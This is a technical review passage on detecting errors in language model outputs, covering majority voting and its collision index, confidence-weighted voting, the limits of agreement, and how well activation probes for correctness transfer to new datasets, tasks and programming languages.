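The ten Handel samples contain seven wrong answers, six "Leipzig" and one "London". The index is (6 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (7 × 6), or 0.71. If the wrong answers had all been different cities, the index would be 0 and "Halle" would have won the vote with three samples out of ten.

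The table shows each result without reasoning, then with it. A problem counts as "mostly wrong" if fewer than half its usable samples are correct.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
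| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. These comparisons share two sets of weights and the same problems, so they can't be treated like ten independent coin tosses, which would all land the same chosen way about once in a thousand tries. Four of the ten differences are individually too uncertain to rule out zero. The index covers only problems with at least two wrong answers, which are much rarer with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had 25 such problems with reasoning and 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had at least two wrong answers.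 The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

The title describes this as reasoning concentrating errors, but reasoning may instead remove the scattered errors and leave the rest. Suppose that without reasoning a model answers "Leipzig" four times, names four other wrong cities once each and gets two samples right. The collision index is 0.21. If reasoning corrects the four scattered answers, only the four "Leipzig" answers are still wrong, and the index rises to 1, although "Leipzig" is no more common than before. Restricting the comparison to shared problems doesn't rule this out, because the scattered errors may be on those same problems. This explanation would also fit the pattern that Tan and colleagues found as models grew. Either way, the remaining errors look more like correct answers to someone watching the agreement score.

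This did not make voting less useful overall for reasoning models. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems that models mostly got wrong from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the distribution of errors can only have much effect on the vote for those problems. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed a quarter of the errors left by a single sample, both in the four reasoning models and in the four others. When most samples were wrong but at least one was correct, the vote found the right answer less often for reasoning models (9.8% against 14.4%), as expected, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

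Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones well. With reasoning off, its AUROC for the two Qwen3 models was about 0.95 on MATH-500 and 0.87 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks together. With reasoning on, it was 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other four. Reasoning lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.06. A formula that combined agreement with five other signals, fitted on MATH-500, did no better than agreement alone on the other benchmarks.

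Some low AUROCs on multiple-choice questions have a simpler cause. If a model has accuracy a, guesses whenever it doesn't know, and has a chance c of guessing right, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. No score computed from the model can tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond, a is 0.386 and c is 0.25, so the limit is about 0.735. The model's agreement AUROC of 0.605 is weak, but less so when compared with that limit than with a perfect score of 1.

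### Can confidence overturn a wrong majority?

If a model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes a majority vote less likely to be right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Halle", 40% of the time and "Leipzig" 60% of the time. One sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of eleven is right only 25% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens with two small models on GPQA Diamond. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The 56.6% and 65.7% figures include questions where the loss was very small, such as when a 2% chance of being right fell to almost zero. They are therefore a better measure of how often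 the most common answer is wrong on these questions than of how much harm voting does.

A possible remedy is to give confident samples more weight:

â = argmax_a Σ_i w_i 1[a_i = a]

In weighted voting, three "Halle" samples with a weight of 0.9 each (2.7 in total) beat five "Leipzig" samples with a weight of 0.5 each (2.5 in total). *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a model that is right 60% of the time. Plain voting needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while weighted voting needs fewer than ten if correct answers get twice the weight of wrong ones. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) write in *VecCISC* that weighted voting tends to be more accurate than plain voting on many popular benchmarks, though it usually needs a second model to judge every solution.

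Althoubi found no such gain in 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks. None was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. The votes differed so rarely that each test had little power to detect a small gain, so these results are better evidence that any gain is small than that there is none.

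Althoubi's null result applies to votes of eight with weights taken from the model's existing output. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) instead use extra computation to regenerate part of the reasoning, and weight each answer by how often it comes back. Across five reasoning models, this matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Reaching the same accuracy with fewer tokens is compatible with Althoubi's finding.

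Bahuguna's measurements suggest why weighting votes by ordinary confidence scores helps so little. They compare the log-probability of the option letter the model gave with that of the next best letter, in 12,672 samples from Qwen2.5-7B. Across all questions, a wide gap was 5.9 percentage points more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. The gap did not clearly differ between correct and wrong answers to the same question. Voting selects only among answers to the same question, so a score can have a respectable AUROC across questions and still be useless as a weight.

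The gaps were also very large. Even samples that went against the most common answer had a median gap of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. The model's written reasoning has nearly determined the answer by the time the model outputs it. If the model reasons that Handel came from Leipzig, it will almost certainly answer "Leipzig", whether or not that is true.

This may explain an odd result in Althoubi's study, which combined six signals in a formula. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the coefficient for the answer's log-probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it, so a more confident answer counted as a sign of error only when reasoning was on. The coefficient was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the four others. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 (−0.080 without reasoning and −0.379 with it), so the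 sign changed within the same weights only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The coefficient for log-probability in a combined formula has a narrower meaning than the paper's abstract suggests. It describes what log-probability adds once agreement, answer length and the other signals are already in the formula, and its sign can differ from that of log-probability alone. Althoubi fitted the formula once per model and gives no error ranges for the coefficients. With reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 got only about 4% of its MATH-500 samples wrong, which left few errors to fit the formula to. The result is a good reason to recheck the direction of a score whenever reasoning is switched on, but it doesn't establish that confident answers from reasoning models are generally worse.

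### Asking in a different way

Repeated samples all start from the same prompt, so they can agree because of something in the prompt. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* by shuffling the answer options on 48 GPQA Diamond questions. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of the questions. For the larger GPT-4.1, the figure was 56%. When fifty samples all choose "C", their agreement may therefore partly reflect the option's position in the list.

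In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other factual questions, then repeated the ones the models got wrong with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings. With ten paraphrases and instructions to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable, meaning that the model got the question right under at least one condition. Another 36% persisted under every condition. In the remaining 2%, the model never got the question right but admitted uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from sample to sample.

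An error that persists across rewordings is not necessarily self-consistent. A model that has never come across Handel may name a different wrong birthplace under every wording, and the disagreement among its answers would expose the error. A model may also answer "Leipzig" ten times out of ten under one wording and "Halle", the correct answer, under another, so a self-consistent error does not always persist. The measured share of errors that persist is also an upper limit, since more rewordings can only turn up more correct answers.

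Seven detectors that use some measure of uncertainty missed persistent and recoverable errors about equally often (34% and 36%). When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors with no admission of uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. These miss rates are averages over several types of detector that differed widely, so they don't show how well agreement alone detects errors. The results do suggest that permission to admit ignorance removes most persistent errors and leaves a small group that is hard to detect.

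Consistency can also mean that a model accepts its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it had that property. They compared this consistency with how often the models repeated known clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a rise of 0.1 goes with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

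Within a single model, the association nearly vanished (0.147, p = 0.66). Concepts that a model handled consistently were not clearly more or less prone to mistakes than its other concepts, so this type of consistency was of no measurable use for deciding which of its answers to distrust. The comparison between models covers only ten models, which differ in many other ways, and the association weakened considerably when one of the twelve consistency tests was left out. The study is still a warning against treating consistency as a mark of reliability when choosing a model.

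### How much a unanimous answer is worth

How likely an agreed answer is to be right depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If it gets 90% of the questions right, about 5% of its unanimous answers are wrong. If it gets half of them right, a third of its unanimous answers are wrong, even though the AUROC is the same in both cases.

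Ding's main results cover 265,000 samples that 53 students drew from GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive in every setting but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 mini when prompted to reason step by step. The students hadn't recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did but were no more accurate. In a smaller check on newer models, with ten samples per question, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The error rate at 80% agreement therefore differs between models, so agreement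 has to be calibrated for each model on questions of similar difficulty.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question catches errors that differ between attempts, such as a guess at an unknown date or a slip in a long calculation. If the cause of an error is present in every sample, as with a common misconception or a faulty method that the model always applies, the wrong answer gets the same low-risk score as a correct one. Drawing more samples from the same prompt won't reveal the error, but rewording the question or reordering the options sometimes will.

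## Do probes trained on a model's activations still detect errors on new kinds of data?

Probes usually keep some of their ability to detect errors on new questions that resemble their training data, but lose most of it on a different task. When the task is different and the answers are short, sequence probability, which needs no training, often detects errors better than a probe.

### How to train a probe

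Training a correctness probe takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with reference answers, and have the model answer them.
2. Label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference.
3. Record the model's activations at a chosen layer and token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token in each.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from those numbers.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression. If h is the vector of activations, the estimated probability that the answer is right is

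p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the activations for "Leipzig" were just the two numbers 2 and −1, and training had produced the weights 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is then −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 that "Leipzig" is right. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score depends only on how far along that direction an answer lies. A small neural network can replace the weighted sum and pick up combinations that no single direction captures.

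Training a probe requires choosing which layer and token to take activations from, and where the labels come from. The token can be the last one of the answer, or the last one of the question if the probe should predict failure before the model answers. Many designs instead average the activations over all the answer's tokens. Most of these choices make little difference when the test data resembles the training data, but they matter more on other data.

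### Conflicting results

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small network, on a language model's activations for true and false statements. They reported that the probe could distinguish true statements from false ones on topics left out of its training. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that such probes failed on negated versions of the statements. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues tested probes on models' own answers. The probes transferred between similar tasks, but on other data they rarely beat scores that need no training.

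In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the failure on negated sentences depends on the layer in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. A probe would do this if it responded to whether the city and country match, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. Probes on middle layers separated true from false sentences of both kinds. The model read these statements rather than writing them, so the results may not apply to answers it produces itself.

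In 2025 three groups, led by Artem Shelmanov, Artem Vazhentsev and Oscar Obeso, reported that newer probe designs transferred well to new kinds of data. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on probes to find out why results disagreed. Thirteen had tested on shifted data, but no two had used the same combination of datasets. Seven reported that their method beat every baseline, but according to the survey's table, none had included both of the obvious ones, token probabilities and a plain probe on a middle layer. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from differences in datasets and baselines.

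### Five degrees of shift

Stacey and colleagues then built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained over 2,000 probes with it. The test sets are three collections of questions with short answers (about two words on average) and three with longer outputs (about 37 words), two of which are news summaries. Each probe gets 1,800 training examples, so the amount of data stays fixed while its source changes. For a short-answer test set such as TriviaQA, the five sources are:

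- the training half of the same dataset
- nine other datasets, covering both questions and summaries
- one other question dataset, MedQUAD, which is about medicine
- three summarisation datasets
- one summarisation dataset

The table shows PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe, a small network of Azaria and Mitchell's type, reads activations averaged over the answer. The quality measure is AlignScore, which estimates how well an answer agrees with the reference.

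| Training data | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

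On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats sequence probability only when it has trained on the same dataset. More complex designs did no better. A two-layer transformer that reads attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) also scored 0.63 in distribution, but −0.27 and −0.36 after training on summaries. With Llama, only one method beat sequence probability when the training and test data differed, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method included sequence probability as a component. With Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability scored 0.64, beating the middle-layer probe even in distribution (0.58).

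Sequence probability stays at 0.57 because it has no training set to change. Its PRR still varied with the test data, from 0.69 on TriviaQA to 0.45 on CoQA (questions about a passage) and −0.01 on the long answers. None of the untrained scores that Stacey and colleagues tried with Llama averaged above 0.10 on long answers, so none would have given an operator a good fallback.

The five settings are also not strictly ordered by difficulty. Training on medical questions gave worse results on short answers than training on summaries, although medical questions are nominally the same task as short answers. The average covers a wide range, from 0.46 on TriviaQA to 0.03 on CoQA. A new dataset usually changes subject, difficulty and answer length together, and ProbeDrift can't separate their effects.

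The main results come from single training runs, which happened to score somewhat high. When the researchers repeated the middle-layer probe's training five times and tested it on a smaller selection of test sets, its average PRR was 0.31 instead of 0.36 for the mildest shift, and 0.22 instead of 0.30 for training on the other task. The loss in performance on new kinds of data is therefore, if anything, larger than the main results show.

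### Why the ranking breaks down

Each PRR in ProbeDrift comes from a single test set, so adding a constant to every score in that set wouldn't change it. To explain these failures, the relation between activations and correctness must be different on the new data.

Stacey and colleagues argue that correctness can still be read from the activations on each dataset, but along a different direction. Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, and that correct trivia answers had a higher first number than wrong ones, while good summaries had a higher second number than bad ones. A probe trained on summaries would put all its weight on the second number and rank trivia answers at random, even though a probe trained on trivia would rank them well.

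Researchers fitted a linear projection to predict answer quality, then tested how well its values tracked the quality of new answers. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation was 0.54 when they fitted the projection on TriviaQA, 0.26 when they used nine other datasets and 0.27 when they used summaries. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with longer answers, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still worked, so the activations still contained information about answer quality.

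*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares directions computed from three sets of fifty multiple-choice questions. Each direction is the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. The sets came from school science, one subject in the MMLU exam, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In two small models, the cosine between any two directions was between -0.15 and 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a third model, the directions partly overlapped.

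A right angle between directions is weaker evidence for the explanation than failed transfer on actual test questions. Fifty questions give a noisy estimate of a direction in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, so even two estimates of the same direction could look far apart. The cosine between random directions in such a space is typically only about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.1 could reflect something shared. The school-science direction did transfer to related MMLU subjects, though not to TruthfulQA.

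Evidence is mixed on whether more varied training data helps a probe learn a more general direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports large drops in performance even for probes trained on every task except the one under test. In ProbeDrift, variety did help. A probe trained on a mix of nine datasets had a PRR of 0.46 on short answers, against 0.26 for one trained on a single question dataset. But the nine included other sets of short questions, so the probe may have benefited more from a few similar examples than from variety. Using four times as many examples helped little, raising the middle-layer probe's score from 0.36 to 0.40 under the mildest shift and from 0.30 to 0.32 on the other task.

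If the activations in the new setting still contain information about errors, labelling some answers from that setting and refitting the probe should recover much of the lost accuracy. This may not take many labels. For two of the models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, a direction fitted to a hundred labelled questions was no more accurate than one fitted to fifty. Those questions were multiple-choice, though, and free-text answers vary in many more ways, so they may need more labels.

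### Could the labels be at fault?

A probe may also fail because it learned a feature that happened to accompany correct answers in its training data, such as brevity. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by changing what the probe predicts. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. If the correct answer is Halle, the word is appropriate in "Halle, True" and "Leipzig, False" but not in "Halle, False" or "Leipzig, True". With equal numbers of all four types, neither the answer alone nor the appended word alone helps the probe.

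They trained these probes on TriviaQA with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary right-or-wrong probes. On HaluEval, another set of factual questions, the new probes had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary ones. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The new probes did better in five of the six comparisons. For two of the models, they did so despite a lower AUROC than the ordinary probes on TriviaQA, as one would expect if the ordinary probes had learned something specific to that dataset.

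A probe can still use shortcuts based on the answer alone, although the paper says that its design removes them and that a successful probe must therefore read the model's own representation of correctness. If 70% of short answers are right, a probe can predict agreement for "short answer, True" and disagreement for "short answer, False", and be right 70% of the time on short answers. This requires combining the appended word with the answer's length, which a small network can learn to do but a linear probe can't unless the model has already computed the combination. This may partly explain why networks beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA in this study.

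The new probes also read activations at a different point from the ordinary ones, at the appended word rather than at the end of the answer, so the comparison changes two things at once. By the appended word, the model may have begun to assess the answer, as it does for P(True). The new probes do transfer better, but the cause is unclear. An AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 on other short factual questions is also modest for such a small change in the data.

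### Design choices that help

The choice of layer matters more than the choice of classifier. Stacey and colleagues compared layers in six models. On average, probes on the middle layer had a PRR of 0.59 in distribution, compared with 0.55 for probes on the last layer. When the probes were trained on a different task, these averages fell to 0.20 and 0.05. One model, Qwen2.5 3B, did better with layers somewhat after the middle. The best layer may also depend on the task, because Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts became readable early in the network and the truth of arithmetic much later.

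Averaging over the answer's tokens also helped, but only under the larger shift, to a different task. Across the same six models, averaging scored 0.20 on that task and the last token scored 0.08, while both scored 0.27 under the mildest shift. In a test on two of the models, a randomly chosen token did about as well out of distribution as the last one.

Making the classifier more complex had little effect on robustness. A linear probe trained by gradient descent (many small corrections to the weights) did about as well as the four-layer network. Linear probes fitted with an exact formula did worse, even though they have the same form, so researchers may disagree about linear probes partly because they fit them differently.

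The choice of labels mattered most for long answers. Stacey and colleagues replaced AlignScore with grades from GPT-5 for both training and testing. On PubMedQA, this raised the middle-layer probe's PRR from 0.39 to 0.69 in distribution, from 0.04 to 0.31 after training on nine other datasets, and from 0.19 to 0.46 after training on summaries. The gains on short answers were smaller but consistent.

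These gains depend on using the same grader for training and evaluation. When AlignScore did the grading, the probe trained on GPT-5's labels scored −0.08, even on the dataset it was trained on. The two graders evidently rate long answers differently. One reason may be that AlignScore gave low marks to answers that said only "yes" or "no", which formed a separate cluster in the activations. On 50 pairs of news summaries, GPT-5's preferences were closer to a human's than AlignScore's were, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. The near-zero results on long answers may therefore be partly due to poor grading, and a fair comparison with sequence probability would need to evaluate sequence probability against GPT-5's grades too.

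### Predicting failure before the answer

A probe can also estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly before it writes anything. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers. The target was the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. They graded the probes by the Brier score (lower is better), with that share in place of the right-or-wrong outcome. These are results for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from 2025:

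| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA (hard facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| None (random guesses) | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| *Model's accuracy* | *49%* | *2%* | *93%* | *90%* |

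Probes transferred well between the two mathematics datasets. The probe trained on TriviaQA's factual questions transferred to those in SimpleQA, but the probe trained on SimpleQA did worse than random guessing on TriviaQA. Transfer between factual questions and mathematics ranged from fair to far worse than guessing.

The last row explains much of this, because a probe trained on GSM8K has learned that the model is nearly always right. Predicting a 93% chance of success for every SimpleQA question would give a Brier score of about 0.83, so the probe's 0.604 may come mainly from probabilities that are too high overall. The probe might still give higher probabilities to the questions the model gets right, in which case recalibration would help. The good results within mathematics are also somewhat less impressive than they look, since predicting 93% for every GSM8K question would score 0.062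 or better without any probe.

Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. For Olmo, the combined probe was almost as good on each of these two datasets as the probe specialised for it. On MMLU, however, the combined probe scored 0.130, worse than either specialised probe (0.121 and 0.114). For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the combined probe was the best of the three on MMLU. Training on mixed data reliably produces a probe that works on the subjects in the mix, but the effect on other subjects is hard to predict.

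### Reading activations and attention together

Gnosis, a larger design, reads the whole answer instead of one token or an average. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built it from two small networks. One compresses the final-layer activations of every token into a vector z_hid. The other compresses the model's attention patterns into a vector z_attn. A third network combines them:

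p = σ(f([z_hid; z_attn]))

The three networks have about 5 million parameters in total, and the language model itself stays unchanged. The training data were about 14,000 competition mathematics problems, with two solutions each, and 40,000 TriviaQA questions. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B:

| Score | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
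| Probe on one token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The first two columns are close to in-distribution tests. The mathematics problems are new but of the same kind as those in training, and the TriviaQA questions come from the same dataset as the training questions. Only MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, differs much from the training data, and some of its questions are also mathematical. Gnosis's lead over entropy shrinks from 0.23 on TriviaQA to 0.07 on MMLU-Pro. The one-token probe falls below entropy on MMLU-Pro, as the probes in ProbeDrift fell below sequence probability. Across five models, Gnosis scored 0.74 to 0.83 on MMLU-Pro and 0.85 to 0.97 on mathematics.

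Ghasemabadi and Niu also tested two changes other than new subjects. Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it came close to its full accuracy after reading 40% of an answer. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked on two larger Qwen3 models. On mathematics, its AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that model. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style. None of the tests involved summaries or other long factual texts, where the ProbeDrift probes did worst. The tests also left out responses without a valid final answer, which made up 36% of the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts at the mathematics problems. An operator would count those as failures too, although a program can detect them without a probe.

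Gnosis's attention maps may transfer to new kinds of data better than its activations do. With attention alone, the AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B was 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro. With activations alone, it fell from 0.87 on TriviaQA to 0.78 on MMLU-Pro. In ProbeDrift, probes on attention also transferred better than probes on final-layer activations, with an average out-of-distribution PRR of 0.21 against 0.06. But middle-layer activations, which Gnosis doesn't use, did better than both, at 0.27.

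## What does an error-detecting probe respond to?

A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones can respond to anything that usually accompanies correctness, such as an easy question or a model's acceptance of its own answer. Question difficulty could account for much of probes' reported accuracy. A probe can also detect a mistake almost perfectly without predicting whether it will lead to a wrong answer.

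### Easy questions and right answers

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets an easy one right nine times and the one about Handel's birthplace right once. A probe gives every answer to the easy question a risk score of 0.1 and every answer about Handel 0.9, so it can't tell "Halle" from "Leipzig". The ten failures and ten successes make 100 failure-success pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is a wrong answer about Handel and the success a right answer to the easy question. The probe ranks these correctly.
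- One pair sets the wrong answer to the easy question against "Halle". The probe ranks it the wrong way round.
- In 18 pairs, both answers are to the same question. These are ties, worth half a point each.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although the probe ranks answers to the same question at chance.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

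Here λ is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which both answers are to the same question, which is 0.18 in the example. If researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no information about how well the probe ranks answers to the same question.

Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. For most problems there was only one other attempt. Although the score used nothing from the solution itself, its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes on reasoning models had reported. Difficulty could therefore produce such figures, though this doesn't prove it did in any particular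 study.

A second experiment tested one of those results. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe applied after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut closely reconstructed that probe using public data, with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems by a 7-billion-parameter model, and got 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527, which is indistinguishable from chance. After four tokens, the probe's scores predicted which problems the model would probably fail, but not which attempts at the same problem would fail.

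The activations contained a little information about the attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training, a new probe reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. The signal came mainly from three problems, and in two of them the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the correct ones.

Other features of a question can also predict failure. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question more easily than to an open one, and that it may be weak in a whole subject. A probe can learn these patterns without measuring the model's knowledge of the particular answer. A probe can also rely on dates. If a test combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training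 data ends, a probe may be able to predict errors just by detecting "2025" in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds obscure questions about older events, which the model also gets wrong, and compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, subject and length.

Still, the difficulty that probes detect is partly specific to the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the answer began. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned briefly about mathematics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that used the words of the question. With long reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 in the same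 setting, so some of the signal remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

A probe that only detects difficulty can help an operator decide which questions need a stronger model or a human check, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to a suitable model from a pool, and matched the best single model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

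Some probes can also tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, though not always better than a program that reads the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that reuses the same layers several times for each token. A probe given the first 48 tokens of each answer had an AUROC of 0.74 on 73 pairs of right and wrong answers. A classifier that used only the words in those tokens got 75% of the pairs right. In a related set of pairs, the conclusion usually came later in the correct answer, and both the probe and the classifier may have detected this difference.

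### Ranking programs for the same problem

Computer code is a good place to separate difficulty from correctness, because a test suite can check many programs written for one problem. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each problem. They trained probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests, using activations from three different points. These are the AUROCs on new problems in the programming language used for training:

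| Activations from | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| End of the finished code | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| A later prompt asking if the code is correct | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did about as well across all programs as one given the finished code. For gpt-oss, seeing the code improved the probe's performance a lot, and the probe ranked programs for the same problem fairly well. A probe can therefore pick up more than problem difficulty. But most of gpt-oss's advantage disappeared when the programming language changed, and the two same-problem figures fell to 0.62 and 0.61.

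Campos and colleagues tested two kinds of distribution shift, between programming languages (Python, C++ and Java) and between benchmarks. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. Predictions of whether a program was correct transferred fairly well between the benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.66 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on BigCodeBench.

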